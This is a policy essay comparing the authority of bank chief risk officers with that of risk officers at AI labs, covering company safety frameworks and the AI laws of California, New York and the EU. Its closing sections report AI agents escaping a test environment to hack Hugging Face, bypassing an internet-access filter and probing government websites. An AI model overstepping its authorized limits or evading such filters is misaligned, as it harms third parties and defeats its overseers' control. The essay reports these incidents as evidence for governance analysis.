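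But Lehman had reason to stay in the programme, because leaving would have put it under European supervision, and Valukas concluded that this gave the SEC authority in practice. The SEC's lawyers acknowledged that the agency had broad authority over Lehman. Cox had told the Senate in February 2008 that the programme allowed the SEC to act quickly on weaknesses at these firms. Courthouse News reported that his successor, Mary Schapiro, called the programme understaffed and flawed in its design, but admitted that the SEC could have pushed the limits of its authority further.

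Compulsory supervision didn't protect everyone either. Three days before his verdict on voluntary regulation, Cox said in another SEC statement that the programme had borrowed its capital and liquidity measures from commercial banking, where they had similarly poor results. One of the failures he mentioned was IndyMac, a mortgage lender whose supervision was compulsory. The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised IndyMac, and it also supervised E*Trade when Brandow's department there shrank to one person.

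Firms' right to leave the programme probably made the SEC more timid, but the agency also lacked staff with the necessary skills and, apparently, the desire to overrule management. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought the SEC had a lawyer's mentality, suited to enforcing rules, and lacked a bank supervisor's skill at judging risks. If he was right, making the programme compulsory would not have helped Antoncic unless the SEC had also changed how it understood its job.

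Lehman is weaker evidence for the claim about CROs than it first appears, because its board agreed with management. The directors knew at the start of 2007 that the limit had risen, and all of them later said they had supported the growth strategy. Someone who believes a CRO's authority comes from the board would also have expected Antoncic to lose. Valukas thought Lehman would presumably have taken less risk if someone had made it follow its own controls, but he did not claim any particular government action would have saved it.

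### The bond trade at MF Global

MF Global, a futures broker, created its CRO post after losing $141 million overnight on unauthorized trades in February 2008. Two consulting firms recommended that it hire a global CRO, and Michael Roseman took the job that August. He reported to the chief executive, sat on the executive team and presented regular reports to the board.

Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, became chief executive of MF Global in 2010 and began buying the bonds of financially weak European governments. Most of the planned growth was in repo-to-maturity transactions, in which MF Global bought a bond with borrowed money and gave the lender the bond as security until it matured. MF Global profited if the bond paid more interest than the loan cost and the government repaid its debt. But if the bond lost value or the lender became nervous before the bond matured, MF Global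 might have to hand over more cash at once.

According to Roseman (2012), in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman*, his concerns grew with the position:

| 2010 | Size of the European bond position | Roseman's warning |
|---|---|---|
| March | Less than $500 million | None at this size |
| June and July | Limit of $1 billion agreed | Governments might default |
| Mid-September | Roughly $1.5 to $2 billion | Default, and increasingly a shortage of cash |
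| Late October | About $3.5 to $4 billion | Both, taking into account the firm's other positions |
| November | Board approves a limit of $4.75 billion | Lenders might all demand cash together |

Part of the argument at the November board meeting was over whether all the countries and lenders would cause trouble at once. If lenders asked for extra cash equal to 5 percent of the bonds' value, MF Global would have to find about $240 million on the full $4.75 billion. If they worried about only one country, with a quarter of the bonds, it would need about $60 million. Roseman presented scenarios of both kinds. Some directors thought simultaneous trouble was implausible, and the board approved the limit on condition that it would review the limit early in 2011.

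In January 2011, about when that review was due, the firm replaced Roseman with immediate effect. His testimony gives no reason. MF Global went bankrupt in October 2011. Risk.net's *Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges* reports that committee members at a 2012 congressional hearing accused the firm of dismissing Roseman for his warnings and hiring a "yes man", and that his successor, Michael Stockman, denied this. In his testimony, Stockman (2012) said that the strategy and the $4.75 billion limit were already in place when he arrived. He also said that the CRO was not formally responsible for managing the risk of running out of cash, though his staff analysed it many times.

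Roseman's case suggests that access to the board is not enough. He insisted on taking the larger limits to the directors, gave them detailed estimates and answered their questions, but they still approved the trade. He also reported to the chief executive whose strategy he was criticizing. A charter clause like E*Trade's might have delayed his replacement, but it would have protected him only if the directors wanted to keep him.

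No supervisor oversaw the whole MF Global group the way the Federal Reserve oversees a bank's parent company, though several regulators watched its brokerage businesses. Roseman mentions these regulators only among the outsiders who had gained confidence in the firm's improvements. According to a news report reposted by Beritabiz (2012), the firm began to reduce its European position in August 2011, around the time regulators were pressing it to raise capital. The source is weak, and MF Global may have had other reasons to sell, since Europe's debt crisis was getting worse that summer. But the timing is consistent with executives paying more attention to a warning once a regulator had made it too.

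Roseman's account may also flatter his own work. He testified that he had built a comprehensive risk framework and the consultants had confirmed it. Treasury & Risk's *Corzine Blamed for MF Global Demise* (2013) reports that, according to the bankruptcy trustee, Louis Freeh, Corzine and the chief financial officer knew by May 2010 that the firm's controls were flawed. Roseman was CRO at the time. The flaws may have been outside his department, but a board that had already seen problems with the controls might have had honest reasons to want a different CRO.

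### Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. It recorded 382 points requiring action and rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. These figures come from FINMA's own account, published in December 2023, nine months after the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over the bank. FINMA cannot fine banks. It asked for that power and for a regime that would hold senior managers personally responsible for their areas.

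FINMA's figures suggest that inspection by itself does little to help a CRO. An executive at Credit Suisse who ignored the risk function in 2020 could expect FINMA to add another finding to the hundreds the bank already had. In March 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it had financed, collapsed. Credit Suisse's CRO left within weeks of the collapse. A law firm's report for the bank's board blamed both the business that dealt with Archegos and the risk staff who should have restrained it.

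Still, FINMA's inability to impose fines explains only part of this. It could already ban individuals from senior posts, confiscate profits and demand more capital, and it imposed a capital surcharge after the Archegos loss. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the bank's leadership was responsible for the crisis, but also criticized FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital rules in 2017. Like Cox in 2008, FINMA had an interest in blaming its failure on a lack of legal power.

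The size of the fines is another reason for doubt. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and the British PRA together fined UBS nearly $390 million for Credit Suisse's conduct over Archegos. The Archegos loss was about fourteen times as large. If the prospect of losing billions didn't make the business listen to its risk managers, a fine of that size probably wouldn't have either, unless executives thought the fine much more likely than the loss. Penalties on individuals might work better, because they fall on the people who make the decision.

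At Silicon Valley Bank, the supervisor, the Federal Reserve, had stronger powers but was slow to use them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023. Examiners began preparing a memorandum of understanding in 2022 but had not issued it when the bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank had also changed the assumptions in its risk models so that its interest-rate risk looked smaller, much as Lehman had raised its limits. A CRO who cited the open findings to the chief executive would have been citing warnings that had so far led to few consequences for the bank.

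### Influence through tools and relationships

A risk officer can also gain influence without help from a supervisor. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo studied this through interviews and fieldwork at two British banks they called Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had similar formal influence, but in practice Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's was hardly visible outside its own specialty.

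Hall, Mikes and Millo attributed the difference to what the risk managers did. Their 2013 article in *Harvard Business Review* described four skills: finding new uses for one's expertise, building tools that carry it to other people, working with colleagues to improve those tools, and helping decision makers understand the results. Their 2015 academic paper concentrated on the tools. Business managers who have helped to design a risk report are more likely to make it part of how they make decisions, and may then use it even when the risk manager is not in the room.

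This is the best evidence for the rival explanation, because the two banks operated under the same national system of supervision but treated their risk managers differently. Supervision can't have been the whole reason for Saxon's success. However, two banks are a small sample, and examiners may have treated them differently. Hall and his colleagues studied influence, and their findings don't establish that Saxon was safer.

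E*Trade's experience provides some support for this. Lam complained that his first committee package was nearly 1,000 pages long, and Brandow's team replaced it with a report of 15 to 20 pages that directors could read in an hour. The team also produced a quarterly comparison of predicted and actual earnings swings, which the full board began to discuss regularly. Brandow preferred to show executives verified data rather than ask for their trust. The same skills also worked on supervisors. When an OCC team wanted the bank to build a second model of its interest-rate risk, Lam argued that the bank had a long record of keeping within strict limits and that the model would cost more than it was worth, and the senior examiner dropped the preliminary finding.

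But supervision had helped create demand for this work. E*Trade's directors needed good reports partly because they had to satisfy the Federal Reserve and the OCC, and Brandow asked the examiners for advice about risk culture and models. A talented risk manager who arrived in 2009 with the same ideas would have had almost nobody to carry them out.

Lehman is harder for the rival explanation to account for. Its risk appetite measure was the kind of tool that Hall, Mikes and Millo recommend. Staff calculated it daily, executives and directors received it regularly, and the rating agency Moody's thought it more complete than most competitors' measures. Everyone used it, but management changed the limit when it got in the way. Business managers like a risk officer's tools when they help them make money or avoid obvious mistakes. They have less reason to accept a result that means giving up a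 deal they still want, and the risk officer may have become influential partly by seldom asking them to do that.

Skill therefore seems to matter most when people disagree because they lack information, as they often do. Saxon's risk managers could win such arguments without mentioning a supervisor. But the people who overruled Antoncic and Roseman had seen the estimates, and either thought the danger remote or wanted the profit enough to accept it. Their cases show that good analysis and access to the top of the firm can fail. An outsider who could make the decision costly might have helped, but neither officer had one, so these cases can't show that it would have worked.

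### The cases nobody investigates

Most of what outsiders know about risk officers' defeats comes from firms that collapsed, which can make ignoring a CRO look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that in a boom 160 firms overrule their CROs and 40 don't, and that 5 percent of each group later fails. Overruling the CRO made no difference in this example, but investigators who examine the ten failures will find that eight of the firms had done it. So had 80 percent of the survivors.

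The example is deliberately extreme, and nobody knows the real proportions. Valukas had more than 250 interviews and about 35 million pages of documents because Lehman was bankrupt and a court had appointed him to investigate. No one investigates a surviving bank this thoroughly. If a CRO persuades a bank to drop a loan that would have ruined it, there is no loss to investigate, and if an examiner's finding helped, confidentiality rules usually keep that secret. The public record therefore omits many cases where CROs and supervisors succeeded, and many where a bank ignored its CRO and came to no harm.

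Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley belonged to the same voluntary programme as Lehman and survived 2008, although with emergency government support. Weak supervision can't explain why they did better than Lehman, so differences inside the firms, or luck, must have mattered as well.

Bert Otto, a senior OCC official, told Bank Director that he had asked his staff what distinguished the banks that came through the financial crisis from those that fared worse. One answer was that the survivors tended to have a process for looking ahead, which helped them find problems early and adjust quickly. Otto gave no numbers, and his staff already knew which banks had survived when they looked for reasons. But banks in both groups had examiners, so having a supervisor can't by itself explain why the survivors acted faster.

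## What company documents and AI laws give an AI-lab risk officer

No federal law requires an American AI developer to have a chief risk officer (CRO). Whether a developer has one, and what the officer may do, depends mostly on the company's own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion was whether the framework provides for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 percent. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve frameworks also scored zero on internal audit, the third line of defence.

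These scores measure what companies have published, which Stelling and colleagues accept may not match practice. A developer could have a powerful risk officer it has never described, or everybody could ignore the one it does describe. But if the chief executive proposes to abolish the post, a bank's CRO can cite a federal rule, while a risk officer at eight of these companies in late 2025 couldn't cite even the company's own framework.

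Governance had the widest gap of any area between the median developer and the best available practice. A developer that copied the best governance commitment from each of its peers would have scored 75 percent, while the median developer scored 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, developers could strengthen the officer's post before they know how to measure the risks well.

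### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic calls its risk officer the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and decides what the policy means in doubtful cases. This is more formal authority than American law gives a bank's CRO.

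The RSO's main chance to object comes with the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the dangers of the company's models, draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the RSO then receive the report and the criticism, and together decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects any development or release plans. They then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose a majority of its directors.

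Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The RSO has a veto if both must consent, but is only an adviser if the chief executive's view prevails. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, sets their pay or can dismiss them, so a chief executive who couldn't overrule the RSO might be able to replace them. James Lam closed this gap at E*Trade with a clause in the risk committee's charter, and Anthropic could do the same.

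In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the RSO. This probably gave the post influence, because a founder is harder to dismiss than a hired executive and colleagues are more likely to listen to one. But it also made the post less independent, because a chief science officer helps to build the models whose risks the RSO judges. A bank would have the same problem if it made its head of property lending the CRO.

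Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two executives' consent, if it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. The case is well chosen, because "our competitors will release it anyway" is the argument an RSO is most likely to hear before a lucrative release. The trust can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and since April 2026 it has had the power to approve the reviewers.

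Unless the trust requests one, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that matters to the overall judgment of risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare that the report leaves out such information. Whether a model is "highly capable" depends on a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

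Anthropic narrowed the second of those tests in July. Suppose AI capabilities have been improving ninefold a year, and progress would now slow to threefold a year if AI research tools weren't keeping it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold progress make a ninefold improvement. Under the July wording the threshold isn't crossed, because overall progress hasn't accelerated. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue as before, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is defensible, but the definition also determines when Anthropic must let an outsider check the RSO's work. Anthropic (2026) had already conceded in February, under an earlier definition, that ruling out its AI research threshold required more subjective judgment than it would like.

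The RSO also has fewer firm limits to invoke than before. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now promises to delay only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. It argues that if one developer stopped alone, the least careful companies could set the pace of AI development. As a result, the RSO must more often persuade colleagues that a release is unwise, when previously they could say that the policy forbade it.

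The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must propose any change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes each change. Lehman's management raised its risk limits much less openly. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it to the RSO or to an executive outside the RSO's reporting line. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

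### OpenAI's committee and Google DeepMind's councils

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also chooses the group's members.

At OpenAI, the authority to stop a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. To do this, it needed California and Delaware not to object. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models",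 even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all of the company's board meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

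Another condition addresses a problem also found in banks, where a duty to shareholders can favour risk. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, treats this as the most important concession. It calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to the charity's purpose. The directors still have to raise money from investors, so the condition removes a legal reason to favour profit but not the commercial pressure.

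Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two boards share most of their members, which makes a confrontation between them unlikely. The agreement mentions halting releases but not halting training or tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Blocking a release couldn't have prevented that. The committee may be able to order safeguards for testing under its broader power to demand safety measures, but someone inside OpenAI would first have to tell it that the tests were dangerous.

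The agreement also gives California something like a supervisor's relationship with one developer, OpenAI. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give notice before it materially changes the safety committee's authority. It must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review that change. A court in San Francisco settles disputes. An OpenAI safety executive can therefore warn colleagues that the attorney general's office may ask about a decision at the next meeting, much as a bank's CRO can warn colleagues that the examiner may ask about one.

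But the agreement gives the state no right to test models or search records at will, and it sets no fines. It rests on the attorney general's authority over charities, which applies because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, so California can't use the same arrangement for Anthropic or Google.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability, an "appropriate" corporate body approves the response. The framework lists internal councils on safety, responsibility and compliance as examples, and names no individual officer. A council may be harder to intimidate than one person, but Google can choose which council decides, and a safety executive who disagrees has no published way to appeal to Alphabet's board.

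### California gives a company's own rules legal force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law gives officials no general right to inspect developers and does not require developers to get approval before a release.

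The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A risk officer at a large AI developer in California can therefore argue that breaking the company's published rule may also break the law. The CRO in the office-loan example couldn't argue this, because the bank broke no law when it exceeded its own 30 percent limit on commercial property. However, Stelling and colleagues caution that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

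The law is weak because the developer writes the rule. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it is hard for a company to violate a promise to consider something. The law may encourage vague promises, since firmer ones create more liability. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the policy that gives the RSO a role isn't necessarily a breach of state law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

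SB 53 also protects the officer directly. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer can't retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. A bank's CRO has a weaker claim to protection when the worry is that a legal loan is imprudent. But under the California law, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An officer worried about a smaller risk would need to rely on other laws.

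California's main case against a frontier developer seems to rest on older laws. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The statute involved prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53.

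The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Whatever the court decides, a risk officer at another lab can now point out that a published safety promise may become evidence in a lawsuit. But a lawsuit comes late (California filed this one four months after the attack), whereas an examiner can raise a concern before anyone has been harmed.

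Florida has asked a court for something closer to the authority to stop work. Its attorney general sought a temporary injunction to prevent OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If courts readily granted such orders, a safety executive's objection would carry much more weight.

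### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has yet applied its main duties. It requires disclosures similar to California's and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York-chartered banks. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports.

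The department already employs people who know how to examine a firm, judge its managers and follow up on weaknesses. But its AI office doesn't have the bank examiners' powers. The office has no authority to refuse a release, and it must rely on the attorney general to sue a developer for the larger penalties. Its usefulness to a risk officer will depend on whether its staff ask searching questions or mainly collect filings.

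Illinois has also enacted a frontier safety law, SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists it with the California and New York laws that a pending federal bill would replace with national rules.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the officer the strongest legal backing. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

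The Commission can examine and penalize AI developers, but it doesn't approve models before release. Its power to seek a model's withdrawal afterwards partly makes up for that. These powers are only a few months old, so an officer who cites them can point to little enforcement history. The Act also applies mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market. The Commission's authority over a model that a company tests or uses only in California is less certain, and some of the worst incidents could happen during that testing or use.

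A Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, comes closest to requiring a chief risk officer (CRO). Signatories must make at least one member of senior management responsible for supporting and monitoring the company's work on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from its most capable models. The code gives a CRO as an example. That person can't also be responsible for core business activities that may produce the risk, such as research or product development. Signatories must also assign oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body, provide adequate resources, and have someone such as the head of internal audit check the work.

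Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. On a plain reading, a chief science officer who runs research couldn't fill this monitoring role, though Anthropic can comply by giving the role to someone other than the RSO. The code protects the officer's independence from the research and product teams, but unlike the OCC's standards for large national banks, it doesn't require the board to approve the officer's dismissal.

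### What the penalties are worth in an argument

In the earlier example, the developer expected to gain $70 million from releasing an AI model that was dangerous to other people. Suppose the risk officer can show that the release would break the developer's published framework. The penalty for one violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million, so even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum, it would still gain $69 million. Canceling the gain would take 70 separate violations under SB 53, or one first violation and 23 later ones under New York's scale, each penalized in full.

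The European maximum is much larger. For a developer with $40 billion of annual turnover, a fine of 3 percent is $1.2 billion. A chance of about 6 percent of the full fine would outweigh the $70 million. If the Commission fined the developer a tenth of the maximum, $120 million, the chance would have to be about 58 percent.

| Law | In force | Examine | Approve before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
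| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Receives reports, no general inspections | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New office assesses developers | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Yes, including access to models | No, but can seek withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

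This arithmetic leaves out embarrassment, lost customers and the risk that a small violation becomes evidence in a larger lawsuit. An executive may also dislike breaking the law. For a risk officer in California, those considerations probably matter more than the fine. They are also less predictable than a capital charge, so it is harder for the officer to give the chief executive a figure.

### The FRONTIER Act and the question of preemption

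Congress could strengthen the American rules or weaken them by overriding state laws (preemption). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to reviews by independent organizations.

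An earlier draft shows how much such a law could help a risk officer. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, the penalties for a single uncorrected violation would have equaled the gain in the $70 million example after 70 days. Developers would have hired their own auditors, which raises doubts about independence, but the audits would have been the nearest American equivalent of regular bank examinations.

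In return, the July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

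Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House. Their win makes a version that protects state laws more likely to pass, but their House majority is short of the 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto if every member voted. On 2 December, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

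The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that some of them conflict with federal rules. Neither action repeals SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but they give a developer's lawyers a reason to tell the risk officer that a state law may not last.

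### The bank officer and the AI-lab officer

An AI-lab risk officer therefore has some regulatory backing. The officer can cite legal penalties and, in Europe, a public authority with the right to examine the model. But the officer mostly lacks protection against dismissal, an examiner who visits regularly, and any official whose consent the company needs before it goes ahead.

| | CRO of a large American bank | AI-lab risk officer |
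|---|---|---|
| Must the post exist? | Yes, under federal regulation | No US federal requirement; signatories of the EU code must give a senior manager the task |
| Who appoints and dismisses? | Board or its risk committee approves, at large national banks | Anthropic's policy doesn't specify; OpenAI's leadership picks its advisory group |
| Who controls pay? | Board or committee approves, at large national banks | No rule in Anthropic's policy |
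| Who hears an objection? | Chief executive and board risk committee | Anthropic: chief executive, with board and trust informed. OpenAI: chief executive, with a board committee above |
| Who inside can stop the business? | Management or the board; the law gives the CRO no veto | Anthropic's officer approves decisions, with no rule for deadlock; OpenAI's board committee can halt a release |
| Who outside can examine? | Federal and state examiners | European Commission; California meets OpenAI's executives quarterly |
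| Who outside must approve? | Supervisors, for mergers, branches and some appointments | Nobody, before a release |
| Who outside can penalize? | Supervisors, with fines, binding orders, growth limits and bans on individuals | State attorneys general, through the courts; European Commission, with fines based on turnover |

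## What AI-lab risk officers can use without a regulator

In the United States, an AI-lab risk officer who opposes a release can't tell the chief executive that an examiner will ask about it next month. The officer can still point to directors, courts, investors, customers, outside evaluators or colleagues who might cause problems for the company if it goes ahead. This support helps less when the developer can take it away, as it often can.

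| Source of authority | What the officer can do with it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop authority in the company's charter | Refuse consent, or ask the body that holds the power to use it | Whoever can amend the charter |
| Direct line to the board, with protection from dismissal | Take a dispute past the chief executive | The board |
| Published safety promises | Warn that a broken promise may support a lawsuit | The company, for future conduct |
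| Securities disclosure | Warn that investors may sue over a misleading statement | Lawmakers and the SEC; the company only by staying private |
| Terms set by customers, insurers and lenders | Show which contract, cover or loan the company could lose | The other party, by waiving the term |
| Outside evaluators who may publish | Warn that the public may learn of the problem | The company, by narrowing or ending access |
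| Staff who resign or report | Warn that colleagues may leave or speak out | The staff themselves; the company can also dismiss them |

### Rules a developer makes for itself

OpenAI's board-level safety committee can halt a release, and OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, which makes this rule harder to withdraw than most that companies set for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves releases and sends risk reports to the board, but has no published protection from dismissal. Jared Kaplan became RSO in 2024, and Sam McCandlish held the post by November 2026, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ETV Bharat. McCandlish is a co-founder, so he probably has the standing to disagree with the chief executive. He says he leads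 much of Anthropic's safety work, which is closer to a bank chief risk officer's position than running its research would be.

Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate would have given any RSO a powerful argument. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later criticized the removal. He also complained that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. According to a summary in the newsletter thezvi, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes by citing a need for flexibility.

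Anthropic had previously revised a 2023 commitment to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model under third-level protections without the promised detailed definition. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

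A developer that openly revises a promise may still have to answer in court for what it did while the promise stood, but an officer who wants to stop the next release can cite only the current wording. The RSO has some protection, because under Anthropic's current policy the chief executive and the RSO must both propose any change. An RSO could probably block a weaker rule by refusing to propose it, but once an RSO agrees to one, a successor who might need the stronger rule can no longer cite it.

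The pledge may have mattered less than it seemed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February. Amodei says it had its powerful Mythos-class models that month but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. In the meantime it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. He estimates that this gave up a large part of a lead of several months. This is Amodei's own account, and thezvi thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of the sacrifices he lists. If the account is right, it supports the view that a risk officer's authority comes mostly from the people at the top, who can also change their minds without anyone outside having a say.

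### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, though no public order required it to. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the trial-and-reward training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

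On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

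It is unclear who inside OpenAI made these decisions. The safety committee may have demanded them, the chief executive may have acted on his staff's advice, or engineers may have refused to continue with a system that kept escaping. Each explanation would imply something different about the risk officer's influence.

The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, and California subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for slower development. OpenAI stopped without being ordered to, but it was under considerable pressure, some of it from government.

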